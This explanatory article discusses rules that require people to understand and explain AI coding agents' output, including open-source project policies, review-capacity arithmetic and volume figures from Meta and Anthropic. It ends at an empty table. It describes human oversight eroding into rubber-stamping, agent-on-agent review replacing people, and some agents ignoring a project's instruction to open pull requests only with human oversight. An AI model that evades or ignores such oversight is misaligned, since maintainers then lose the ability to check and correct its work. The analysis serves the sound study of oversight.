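# Requiring people to understand and explain AI work when there is too much of it to review

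## What does it mean to require that a person understands an AI's work?

An understanding requirement is a rule that a group accepts an AI's work only if a named person understands the work and can explain it. Some software projects and workplaces have such rules, and some proposals for AI safety include them. They respond to the problem that AI systems can now produce work faster than people can read it.

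Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice because the connection to the bank drops, the shop's software retries the payment, and both attempts go through. A programmer at the shop asks an AI system to fix the problem, and it produces a 1,200-line change, about 24 printed pages. The shop requires whoever submits a change to be able to explain it, so to submit this one she must be able to explain code she didn't write.

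A program is written as text called source code, and a team usually keeps one main copy of it. A programmer who wants to change the program works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the changes into the main copy. (Engineers at Meta call it a diff.) Colleagues can then comment on the proposal line by line while automated checks test the program, according to *About pull requests*, a guide from GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code. When everyone is satisfied, somebody merges the change into the main copy. In code review, someone other than the author examines the change.

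The AI system in the example is a coding agent. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) running in a loop, in which it can read and write files, run commands and tests, and try again until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. Giving the agent a task means delegating decisions as well as typing. The agent, rather than anyone at the shop, decided how long to wait before retrying a payment, how to recognise that two attempts belong to one order, and what to do when the bank answers late.

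### Four strengths of the rule

"She must be able to explain it" could mean several things. Four versions are worth keeping apart:

1. Reading: a person has read the work.
2. Answering: the person who submits the work can answer questions about it.
3. Independent understanding: a reviewer other than the submitter understands it.
4. Repair: someone could fix it without the AI.

The least demanding requirement is that a person read the work. The programmer can meet it by going through her 24 pages. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, gives a hypothetical case in which reading achieves very little. A model writes a feature that contains a division by zero. The developer reads the change without paying close attention, which is enough to comply with a reading rule, and approves it. During enrolment the program reaches the faulty expression and fails, and a student cannot enrol.

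If the programmer is required to answer questions, a colleague might ask what happens if the bank confirms the first payment after the second has already gone out. She has to know, or be able to work it out from the code. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a large project that makes tools for turning source code into runnable programs, requires contributors to read and review everything a model wrote and to be able to answer questions about it. However, the programmer could paste the question into the agent and send back its reply. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want tests of understanding that people take without live AI help, to check whether they can still reason when the help is missing or wrong. Questions also cover only a sample of the work, so she might do well on three about retries and have no idea what half of the files are for.

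Independent understanding requires a second person to spend time on the work. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, lists abilities that would count as evidence of it: predicting how the system behaves on unseen inputs, locating where a given change must go, telling the behaviours that matter from the incidental ones, and reconstructing the reasons for a design. At the shop, a colleague with this understanding could work out, without running the program, what a customer will see if the bank is down for ten minutes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a correct change can be hard to review if it arrives with no rationale, no test evidence and nobody accountable for it. If the submitter skips her part, the reviewer has to do all the work of understanding the change. The programmer Simon Willison, whose writing appears in *How developers split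 roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), describes junior engineers who give their coworkers giant untested pull requests and expect them to handle the rest in review.

AI agents have also made it less clear who counts as an independent reviewer. In a sample of public GitHub projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined by no one except the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding share for human-written ones was 21.5%. The rate of independent review is higher for agent code than for human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, and lower if the developer counts as the author, since they ordered it. A rule that requires independent understanding has to treat the developer as the author, because otherwise the developer's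 own check would satisfy it.

Repair happens after the merge. If the shop starts charging people twice again one night, and the agent is unavailable or has tried three fixes and made things worse, somebody has to find the fault in the 1,200 lines and correct it without breaking anything else. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accept working code before they can explain, modify and maintain it safely. They build up comprehension debt, the gap between what a system contains and what the people responsible for it understand, and put off closing it. When a bug appears, some of these developers hand the diagnosis back to the AI.

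There is a little experimental evidence on how much a person loses by not having written the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small task by hand and another with a chat model, then look for errors planted in both programs. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and worked 20% faster on it. The gap is modest, but each task called for only a single method (a short named block of code), and participants searched for the errors in the same session. Repairing an error also takes more than finding it. The gap would probably be larger with 1,200 lines of code and a delay of several months.

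The four versions are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. The programmer might be able to repair a change that no colleague understands, and a reviewer might follow it well enough to spot a fault but not to fix one at night. Written policies tend not to distinguish between the versions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies of open-source projects and found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, a category that covers reviewing, understanding and testing. PostHog's policy, for instance, reads "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain". Another project tells contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line".

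### Explaining the work and explaining the model

An understanding requirement concerns only the work, not the model that produced it. To explain the payment change, a programmer says what it does, under which circumstances, and why that is a reasonable way of doing it. Explaining the model would mean showing how the numbers inside a neural network combined to produce this text and not some other, which is studied in a research field called interpretability. The programmer can meet the requirement while knowing nothing about neural networks, much as a lawyer can check a translated contract without knowing what went on in the translator's brain. An account of the network would not by itself show whether customers pay twice. Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They hold that oversight depends on a person being able to reproduce the system's reasoning when the system is absent, disputed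 or wrong, rather than on the system displaying that reasoning.

The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse when someone asks "why". If asked why a program waits thirty seconds before retrying a payment, a human author can report what they had in mind. Practitioners in the material that Agarwal and colleagues collected complain that agent-written code has no such person behind it, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent. But the reviewer needs a justification, which might be that this bank nearly always answers within twenty seconds, so retrying sooner than that would risk a duplicate payment. Whether that reason is good doesn't depend on what inside the model led to the number thirty.

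### What the rule is for

A group might require a person to understand an AI's work in order to find faults, establish who is responsible, keep knowledge in the group, or limit how much the group delegates. The first three aims are older than coding agents.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they reviewed code, and 44% ranked finding defects first. Yet only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects, and most of those were about simple logic errors. They thought this was because reviewers often didn't understand the code change well enough. Respondents said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other aim of review. This is a decent argument for requiring people to understand an AI's work, but it gives little support to requiring only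 that they read it.

Responsibility is a separate matter, because somebody has to answer for a failure whether or not anyone could have caught it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes code review as a way of distributing responsibility within a team, and observes that tools cannot bear any. But it is easy to get someone to sign off, and Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval records that a person with authority acted, not what that person understood. They connect this to what the researcher Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure after having had little real control. If the shop's programmer signs for a change she cannot follow, the shop can discipline her for the double charges even though she was not in a position to prevent them.

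Teams also review code to learn. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that they wanted more than one knowledgeable person for each part of a program. Wheeler ties this to the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programming means building a "theory" of the program, an understanding of how it behaves, why it is structured as it is, and how to change it without breaking it. Writing the code usually forced the author to build such a theory, at least for a while, but merging an agent's code does not, so a team can no longer use the record of who changed what to tell who understands what. Requiring people to understand the code is meant to restore the understanding that authors used to gain by writing it.

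Limiting delegation is the aim that people state least often. Someone who must understand the payment change will come across the thirty-second wait and can overrule it. The group then hands over no more decisions than its members can follow. This limit would be useful even if the agent never made a mistake, because the shop may want to decide for itself how long its customers wait. Lin and colleagues have a similar aim when they ask that automation not outpace people's capacity to comprehend, verify and govern the results.

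Actual policies have motives beyond these four aims. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found that open-source projects were trying to protect quality, accountability, newcomers' learning and the scarce attention of maintainers, the people who run a project and decide what enters it. Protecting maintainers' attention comes close to limiting volume. The projects also had legal concerns, which understanding does little to settle, because a person can follow every line of a function without knowing where the model got it.

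### Why the rule acts as a brake

The shop could run ten agents and have ten such changes before lunch. If each change needs a person who understands it, the main copy grows only as fast as people come to understand changes, and an eleventh agent only lengthens the queue. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare how fast decisions come up for approval with how fast a person can meaningfully verify them. As long as decisions arrive no faster than people can verify them, an approval can rest on understanding. The limit is the group's review capacity, which is the amount of work the available people can examine with understanding in a given time. That capacity depends on how much one person can take in during a day. It also depends on the version of the rule, because a rule that requires only reading lets more changes through than one that requires independent understanding.

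Requiring understanding limits how fast work can be approved. A group can loosen that limit openly by adding reviewers, setting aside more hours or asking for smaller and clearer changes. The limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, when people keep approving work but stop examining it closely enough to understand it or find a fault. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review, and programmers call it rubber-stamping. An approval after a day's study and an approval after ten seconds look the same in the record. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the change comes abruptly, at a threshold past which verification no longer influences the decision. They derive this from assumptions, including that the organisation favours speed over depth, and offer no measurements, so the abruptness is a conjecture. Even if the change is gradual, the requirement can fail while every approval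 is still in place.

### Why a substitute can succeed and fail at once

Code review has several aims, so a replacement for human understanding can serve one well and another badly. Houck (2026) remarks in *What are code reviews even for?* that if review had only ever been about defects, full automation would start to look inevitable.

Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review what the first agent wrote, with people stepping in when the agents are uncertain or the stakes are high, and argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost than people. This is plausible for finding faults, since an agent can have the whole file, the tests and the history in view for every change and does not get tired. Monperrus makes an exception for responsibility, keeping human approval for cases such as regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable. To share knowledge,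 the proposal relies on explanations that agents write on demand, though Monperrus concedes a risk to the informal conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads. Adding a second agent does not limit delegation, because it delegates the review as well, and the proposal is meant to remove the bottleneck of human review.

A cap on volume has nearly the opposite strengths. Kilo Code, one of the projects that Hora and colleagues studied, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. This limits how much the project takes on, but it doesn't screen out faulty changes.

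A product can make the user responsible for an AI's work while doing the checking itself. Farrag and Saber compared the terms of service of Cursor, a coding tool, with its documentation. Under the terms, the user is responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it. According to the documentation, Cursor carries out the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. If that judgement is wrong, the user is still responsible for the code.

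## What happened when open-source projects made understanding a condition?

Open-source projects are a good place to study an understanding requirement because anyone can send them a change, and they publish their rules and review queues. Rules about AI are still fairly rare. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found them in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and 74% of those required some human involvement.

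### LLVM's "human in the loop"

LLVM adopted its policy in January 2026. According to the note accompanying it, LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, maintainers had always received some worthless submissions and had coped without a formal rule, but the number produced with language models grew during 2025. An earlier draft was titled "start small, no slop".

LLVM requires contributors to read a model's output before they ask anyone else to look at it, and to answer questions about it. These rules apply to bug reports, design proposals and review comments as well as code. Contributors should also be confident that the work deserves a maintainer's time. LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description of a change themselves and include anything they are unsure of.

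Of the four strengths of the rule, LLVM adopts two, saying that contributors "must" read the code and "should" answer questions about it. It doesn't require that they be able to repair the code later, and it leaves independent understanding to ordinary code review. It mentions full understanding only when advising newcomers to start with contributions small enough to understand completely. This is sensible, since a newcomer has some chance of following a twenty-line change but very little chance of following 1,200 lines. LLVM also forbids using AI on "good first issues", easy problems that maintainers set aside for beginners. An automated fix to one of these saves the project little work and deprives a beginner of the practice.

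The policy's central idea, though, is about reviewing effort more than understanding. LLVM takes the term "extractive contribution" from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, where it means a contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. A contributor could understand every line of a 900-line rewrite that corrects one error message, and the rewrite would still be extractive. LLVM's example of a valuable submission comes with a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether an optimisation preserves what the code does. Such a proof makes a change easier to trust, regardless of how well its author understands it.

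If an LLVM maintainer thinks a submission breaks the policy, they first paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify why it deserves a review. The author can then make the change smaller or more useful. When a submission clearly isn't making progress, maintainers label it "extractive" so that colleagues can spend their time on other work, and if the author still doesn't improve it, moderators lock the conversation. Nobody has to show that the author failed to understand the work. LLVM concedes that nobody can objectively weigh a change's value against the work it creates, so it lets maintainers decide. This makes the policy easy to enforce, but maintainers will presumably reject some good changes that looked bad at a glance.

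### A copy, a stricter rule and a ban

The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool that bundles the files of a web application, uses much of LLVM's wording. It has the same requirements to read the work and answer questions about it, but it only encourages people to disclose their use of AI, while LLVM requires them to label it. It also leaves out LLVM's ban on agents that act without human approval and its procedure for breaches. LLVM had copied some of its text from a draft by Fedora, another open-source project. The spread of similar rules is weak evidence that they work, because projects have been borrowing one another's text rather than arriving at it separately.

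The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ask for more. Their *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* use the "answering" version of the rule and require contributors to understand their entire submission and be able to defend all of it. A maintainer can demand explanations until satisfied that the submitter fully understands how the code works, and can reject the work without a detailed review if the submitter doesn't understand it.

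The Linux kernel has meanwhile relaxed its rules on labelling. In an earlier version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page, maintainers asked for an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. They decided in October 2026 to drop the tag, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), and the page no longer mentions it. Under the current page, the human submitter is still responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Maintainers also still want to know how a patch came about, but they now expect the cover letter to explain this, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

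The kernel's strict wording has not protected its reviewers from poor AI-generated patches. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer, stepped down from reviewing memory-management code because there were so many of them. By one estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, they made up at least half of the incoming work.

Zig, a programming language, bans AI contributions altogether. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids people to submit code or prose from a language model, paraphrase it, or even use a model to correct their spelling. The blog post *Zig’s Anti-AI Contribution Policy* quotes the reasoning for the ban, which is that reviewers spend time on a newcomer's first pull request in the hope of gaining a trustworthy colleague, and even a perfect one written with a model's help would not serve that purpose. By this reasoning, it doesn't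 matter whether the submitter can explain the code.

The game engine Godot has come close to banning AI because of concerns about understanding. Its foundation told contributors that it could not trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it, PC Gamer reported. This is the "repair" version of the requirement, but Godot enforces it by restricting AI use instead of testing contributors. According to 80 Level, contributors may use AI only for menial tasks such as code completion, and must disclose when a model helps write code. Godot also calls review the largest bottleneck in the engine's development, and now requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature.

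A ban on AI-written code depends heavily on people being honest about their tools. Reviewers rarely know how an author produced each line, as Rahman and colleagues point out, and have to guess from cues such as the description and the author's replies. This makes a ban harder to enforce than it looks, even though the maintainer only has to ask whether a model wrote the code, not whether the author understands it.

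### DataFusion under load

Some evidence suggests that written policies change how people behave. Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found more disclosure and richer discussion during review in projects that adopted explicit AI policies. This is only an association, and it is weak evidence about projects that receive more work than their reviewers can read.

In 2026, Apache DataFusion began requiring contributors to understand the work they submitted. DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a data system that works out how to answer a question put to a database. Its documentation already asked authors to review their own pull requests, but many apparently did not. Andrew Lamb (2026), a DataFusion maintainer, describes the result in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account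 opened 12 in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests, and several had sent work to more than 20 projects within a month, so it is hard to believe that anyone had checked each one carefully.

The maintainers limited contributors without write access (permission to change the main copy directly) to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb argues that the cap makes people choose which of their changes matter most and explain the choice. It stops one account from flooding the queue but doesn't limit the total. At three each, 167 accounts could have 500 pull requests open, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

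DataFusion also added an instruction to its AI policy asking agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Agents can ignore this, so maintainers began closing unsupervised submissions sooner. They use a script to find unusually prolific authors who probably put little effort into each change, and they close a pull request if its author leaves review comments unanswered or pastes back an agent's unedited reply. Lamb had always been reluctant to close other people's pull requests, but he changed his mind when he decided that such contributors were in effect stealing his attention.

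DataFusion also changed where it runs its automated tests. It used to test every submission on the Apache Software Foundation's share of computing time, and on some days in the autumn a test job waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to each contributor's own copy of the project, where they use the contributor's allowance, and the wait fell to minutes. Lamb's account shows no other measure's effect as clearly, but this one saved machine time, and the maintainers' own time was scarcer.

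Lamb also started reviewing pull requests that colleagues had already approved, because some maintainers seemed to be approving work based only on an agent's review. In one case, the code came with long explanatory comments. Over a few rounds, Lamb asked the author to read the comments and put them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. In another, the first version of the tests and code had more than 1,200 lines. The version that DataFusion merged had 191 and made the change in behaviour easy to see.

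These are good results, but Lamb chose them as successes and doesn't report how many hours they took or how many authors gave up when questioned. The larger reduction is also weaker evidence for questioning authors, because much of it came from writing the tests differently. Still, the two cases show that much of the code was unnecessary. Without Lamb's intervention, anyone repairing the code later would have had to read through the excess.

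In a third case, asking each author to understand their own work would not have been enough. Several people sent patches for the way DataFusion handles subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and created further bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped the series and began designing a general solution. An author might have understood one of these patches, but an understanding of the component they all changed was missing, and a rule that applies to one submission at a time doesn't require that.

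By 1 December 2026 the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb did not expect this to change.

### Submitting costs a prompt, checking costs attention

Before coding agents, maintainers could rely largely on the effort of writing a change to screen contributions. Lamb felt obliged to review anything a person had cared enough to write, since that person must have learned something about DataFusion first. LLVM maintainers would often review whatever came in because posting a change was a sign that somebody might stay. Nobody had to test whether authors had a basic understanding of their work, because they could hardly have produced it without one.

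A short prompt is now enough to produce a pull request, so a maintainer has to check whether the author understands the change. This means reading enough of it to think of a question that the description doesn't already answer, and then judging the reply. If this takes twenty minutes, checking the 12 pull requests that one account opened in under three hours would take four hours, before anyone had reviewed the code properly. A respondent to the survey by Rahman and colleagues complained of work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The reply may also not be the author's own. In an October post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes getting what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes.

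So maintainers have to spend their own time enforcing a rule that is meant to protect it. Provisions that let them refuse work without a full review, such as LLVM's standard reply, matter because they move the burden of proof back to the submitter.

Maintainers can also save time by deciding whom to review first. Lamb now favours people who use the software, people who have contributed before, work that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb used to give newcomers priority and admits that the new order makes it hard for them to build a record. Newcomers may face similar difficulty in other projects. According to Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and found that the share of one-time contributors' work that got merged was about 18% lower than they would otherwise have expected.

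### What reviewers say they want

In October 2026 Rahman and colleagues published their survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, recruited by email from GitHub projects and through LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. The survey covered how AI had changed their reviewing, what they looked for before starting a review, and what they thought was fair.

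Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. They answered once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept the human's change and 73.6% the AI's. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), where the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. This makes sense, because a refactor's author claims that the code's behaviour hasn't changed, and tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. For security-sensitive code, few were likely to accept either kind of change without more explanation (8.4% and 5.4%). The questions about human work always came first, and those about AI work put more emphasis on explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship.

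Respondents also said how they would treat a newcomer they suspected of dropping off AI-generated work. The most popular answer (55.6%) was to have the person demonstrate understanding before review. Only 12.6% would close submissions that looked like unmodified AI output. In projects' written policies, however, the most common countermeasure is to close such work aggressively. Rahman and colleagues suggest that projects with many submissions may have made closure a formal practice, or that respondents answered in ways that made them look good. DataFusion fits the first explanation fairly well, since Lamb wanted to review everyone's work and began closing submissions only when there were too many.

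The survey also asked what made a newcomer's AI-written work credible. A professional response to initial feedback got high weight from 82.4% of respondents, and an active GitHub profile from only 23.4%. Lamb's order of priority relies partly on the kind of evidence that few respondents weighted heavily. But a maintainer can look at a profile in seconds, and has to spend time giving feedback before seeing how someone responds to it, so an overloaded maintainer may have to rely on the weaker signal.

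### A maintainer who welcomes the contributions

Some maintainers welcome AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal windows, and he is grateful for them. Early AI-written fixes mostly covered up symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year they have usually been close to right. People who would once have sent only a bug report now include a proposed fix, and de Icaza values even a flawed fix as proof that a real user ran into a real problem.

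De Icaza runs reviews with Claude and ChatGPT before reading a patch line by line, and says these reviews routinely find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. The results go back to the contributor as suggestions. If the contributor of an important fix has disappeared, de Icaza cleans up the code and merges it. LLVM expects the submitter to understand the code, but in this case the maintainer does that work and also pays for the AI tools.

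De Icaza and Lamb probably disagree partly because they receive work from different kinds of contributors. De Icaza describes people who hit a bug while using SwiftTerm, whereas Lamb suspects that many DataFusion submissions began with a prompt to find and fix bugs in open-source projects generally. By putting actual users first, Lamb is trying to get back to something like de Icaza's situation. De Icaza would still require contributors to understand the problem, test the fix and discuss it themselves, and has no patience with what they call a "Promptsplainer", who pastes a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and sends back the output.

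De Icaza objects to rules about which tools people used. They offered Godot a small bug fix that their team had already tested in production, one of 60 to 80 improvements in the team's own copy of the engine. Godot rejected it because de Icaza had disclosed the use of AI. De Icaza argues that such a rule penalises contributors who are honest about using AI and rewards those who don't disclose it. It also keeps useful fixes in private copies, which AI has made easy to maintain. De Icaza would rather maintainers held people accountable and used better review tools, but concedes that this is hard to scale up in projects where a few core maintainers are already overworked.

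## How much AI output can one person understand?

DataFusion's queue kept growing because its maintainers could not understand changes as fast as other people's agents produced them. How much code an understanding requirement can cover depends on how fast people can read and understand code and how fast new code arrives. Researchers have studied how people read code since the 1970s, almost entirely using code that other people wrote. The most informative figures on how fast code now arrives are from 2026.

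### What researchers measured before AI agents

The first reviews to be studied closely were formal meetings. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) reported substantial gains in quality and productivity from inspections, in which programmers with assigned roles went through a design or a piece of code together. Inspections took a lot of people's time, so companies wanted to know how much of it they needed. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate the effort reviewers put into each thousand lines to how well the inspection worked. Bell Labs used the model to recommend how long reviewers should prepare and how many lines they should cover in an hour.

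Reading speed is therefore partly a choice. Anyone can get through the shop's 1,200-line payment change in ten minutes, but they will probably miss faults they would have found in three hours.

The code review limits that programmers quote most often come from a study at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers working on a teleconferencing product reviewed every change before it entered the main copy of the code. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, according to CM Crossroads, a trade site. Its rule of thumb is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. Beyond those limits, reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines.

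These limits are rough. Smart Bear Software, which ran the study, also sold Code Collaborator, the tool that Cisco's developers used, so it had a commercial interest in advising people to review small pieces often. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study was of lightweight review, with no meetings or printouts. Conley explains in a blog post that the tool's own records of defects were not wholly reliable, so the defect counts come from 300 reviews picked at random. A "defect" meant any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. Reviewers sometimes took widely different amounts of time over the same code, and nobody found a clear reason. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance because much of the code is repetitive, in which case overloaded reviewers are only part of the explanation.

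Still, 500 lines an hour leaves about seven seconds for each line. For difficult code the real limit is probably a good deal lower.

Google's reviewers mostly stayed well within these limits. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) studied about nine million reviewed changes there and found that the median change altered 24 lines and that developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Five years earlier at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird had concluded that the main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change and the reasons for it.

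All of this work predates coding agents, but the findings about readers should still apply. Whoever or whatever wrote the code, people can keep only so much of a program in mind, get tired, need to know why a change exists, and miss more when they hurry. Google's figures of 24 lines and three hours, however, come from a time when every line took somebody effort to write, and there's no reason to expect them to last.

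The Cisco figures also suggest that developers used to have time to understand everything. At 400 lines an hour, one careful reading of 3.2 million lines takes 8,000 hours. Split among 50 developers over ten months, that is less than four hours a week each, which is close to what Google's developers spent. The Cisco developers may not have used the time well, since their 2,500 reviews averaged 1,280 lines each, more than three times the recommended maximum.

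### A model of review capacity

Suppose people have H hours for review each week and can understand c lines of code an hour. They can then understand at most cH lines a week. If V lines arrive that week, the share that anyone understands is at most cH/V, or all of it if cH is larger than V. Under a strict understanding requirement, a group can accept at most cH lines a week, however large V becomes.

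Suppose the online shop gives one colleague ten hours a week for reviews, and she understands 400 lines an hour, so her capacity is 4,000 lines a week. If an agent produces one change the size of the payment fix, she can understand all of it in three hours. If ten agents produce ten such changes a week, V is 12,000 lines and she can understand at most a third. Under a strict rule, the shop merges three changes a week and the queue grows by seven. After ten weeks the queue holds 70 changes, and she would need another 21 weeks to clear it even if the agents stopped. If the shop merges everything, at least two thirds of the new code goes in without her understanding it.

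The formula overestimates how much she can understand. It assumes that she never rereads a line and that one reader is enough. It also treats c as fixed, although people read familiar code faster than unfamiliar code, and the Cisco results suggest that c falls as changes get larger. The "repair" version of the rule is harder to meet than the formula implies, because someone who has to fix the payment code at night needs to understand all the code it touches, including code the shop merged last year, which she may have forgotten.

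### Volume at Meta

Meta has published figures that fit into this model. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents.

Multiplying the two (2.059 × 1.51) gives about 3.1 times as many lines per developer as a year earlier. If reviewers' hours and reading speed stayed the same, a team that previously had exactly enough time to understand all its code could now understand 32% of it, and a team that had twice the time it needed could now understand 64%.

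This calculation assumes that changes merged by a person are about the same size as other changes, because the figure for lines covers only the first kind and the figure for changes per developer may cover both. It also assumes that each developer still spends as many hours reviewing as before. To keep up, someone who used to review for three hours a week would need more than nine. The assumption that c stayed the same is probably too optimistic. Changes at Meta doubled in length, which raises V and, if reviewers do worse on long changes, also lowers c.

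Adams and colleagues' observations are consistent with a shortage of review capacity. The percentage of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. They concluded that a process in which people read most changes does not scale, and Meta now lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes.

Under a strict understanding requirement, a team already at its limit would have accepted no more code per developer than the year before, because cH did not grow. About two thirds of what its developers and agents produced would have joined the queue.

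### Volume at Anthropic

The growth at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is steeper. Anthropic (2026) gives an average of around 2,500 merged code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day "as of September", but the second figure appears to be a record rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which has about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Daily changes rose nearly sevenfold from the May average to the early September level, rather than the twelvefold that the 30,000 figure would imply.

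Some of that growth comes from hiring, so the increase per engineer is smaller, though still large. Anthropic's software engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that line-by-line review by people is incredibly difficult, if not impossible, at this speed.

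Anthropic has also estimated how long its staff would need just to read what their agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists their estimates by department. Reading one week of agent output would take an employee 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

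Wilmers and colleagues got these numbers by counting the tokens (fragments of words) that Claude produced, converting them at 0.75 words per token, and assuming that people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words a week, or roughly eleven copies of *War and Peace*. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours could get through about 9% of it, and ten hours of reading would cover 2.4%.

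The estimate counts all the text from sessions that employees ran interactively, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. That makes it too high, because an understanding requirement applies only to submitted work, and much of the text is presumably running commentary or drafts that the agent later replaced. But the estimate is too low in another respect, because 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose. At that speed, a reader would finish the payment change in well under an hour and might have little idea whether customers still pay twice. The 424 hours indicate how far apart the two quantities are, but they can't be used as V in the formula.

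The smaller numbers may matter more for rules outside programming. A lawyer or policy specialist could manage 26 hours of required reading a week, but that is nearly two thirds of a normal working week, and it doesn't include time to check sources.

Agents also take up reviewers' time with tasks other than reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The waiting is not a loss in itself. As Hochstein points out, Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether it matters to the business that agents stay busy, and an idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer. But an engineer quoted in the study complained that agents present trivial requests with the same urgency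 as serious ones. The time the engineer spends working out which requests matter comes out of H.

### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers are coping, which volume figures don't measure. The study took place at a large multinational software company where developers have widespread access to AI. The paper doesn't name the company, though three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Bird co-wrote the 2013 study there.

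They first interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each, mostly people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks. They then used the interviews to write a survey, which they emailed to 28,130 people chosen at random from those who had recently commented on code. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026, and they analysed 2,590 full or partial responses. Respondents saw different sets of questions, so most comparisons with the time before AI-assisted coding use answers from only around 300 people.

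Of the 911 people who answered a question about the previous six weeks, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had been difficult, and 18% disagreed. Of the 825 who could compare this with the time before authors used AI, 56% found keeping up harder now, and 22% found it easier.

Newman and colleagues also asked whether particular problems came up more or less often than at that earlier time. The table leaves out people who noticed no difference, and the last column shows the result of a statistical test.

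| Problem | More often | Less often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
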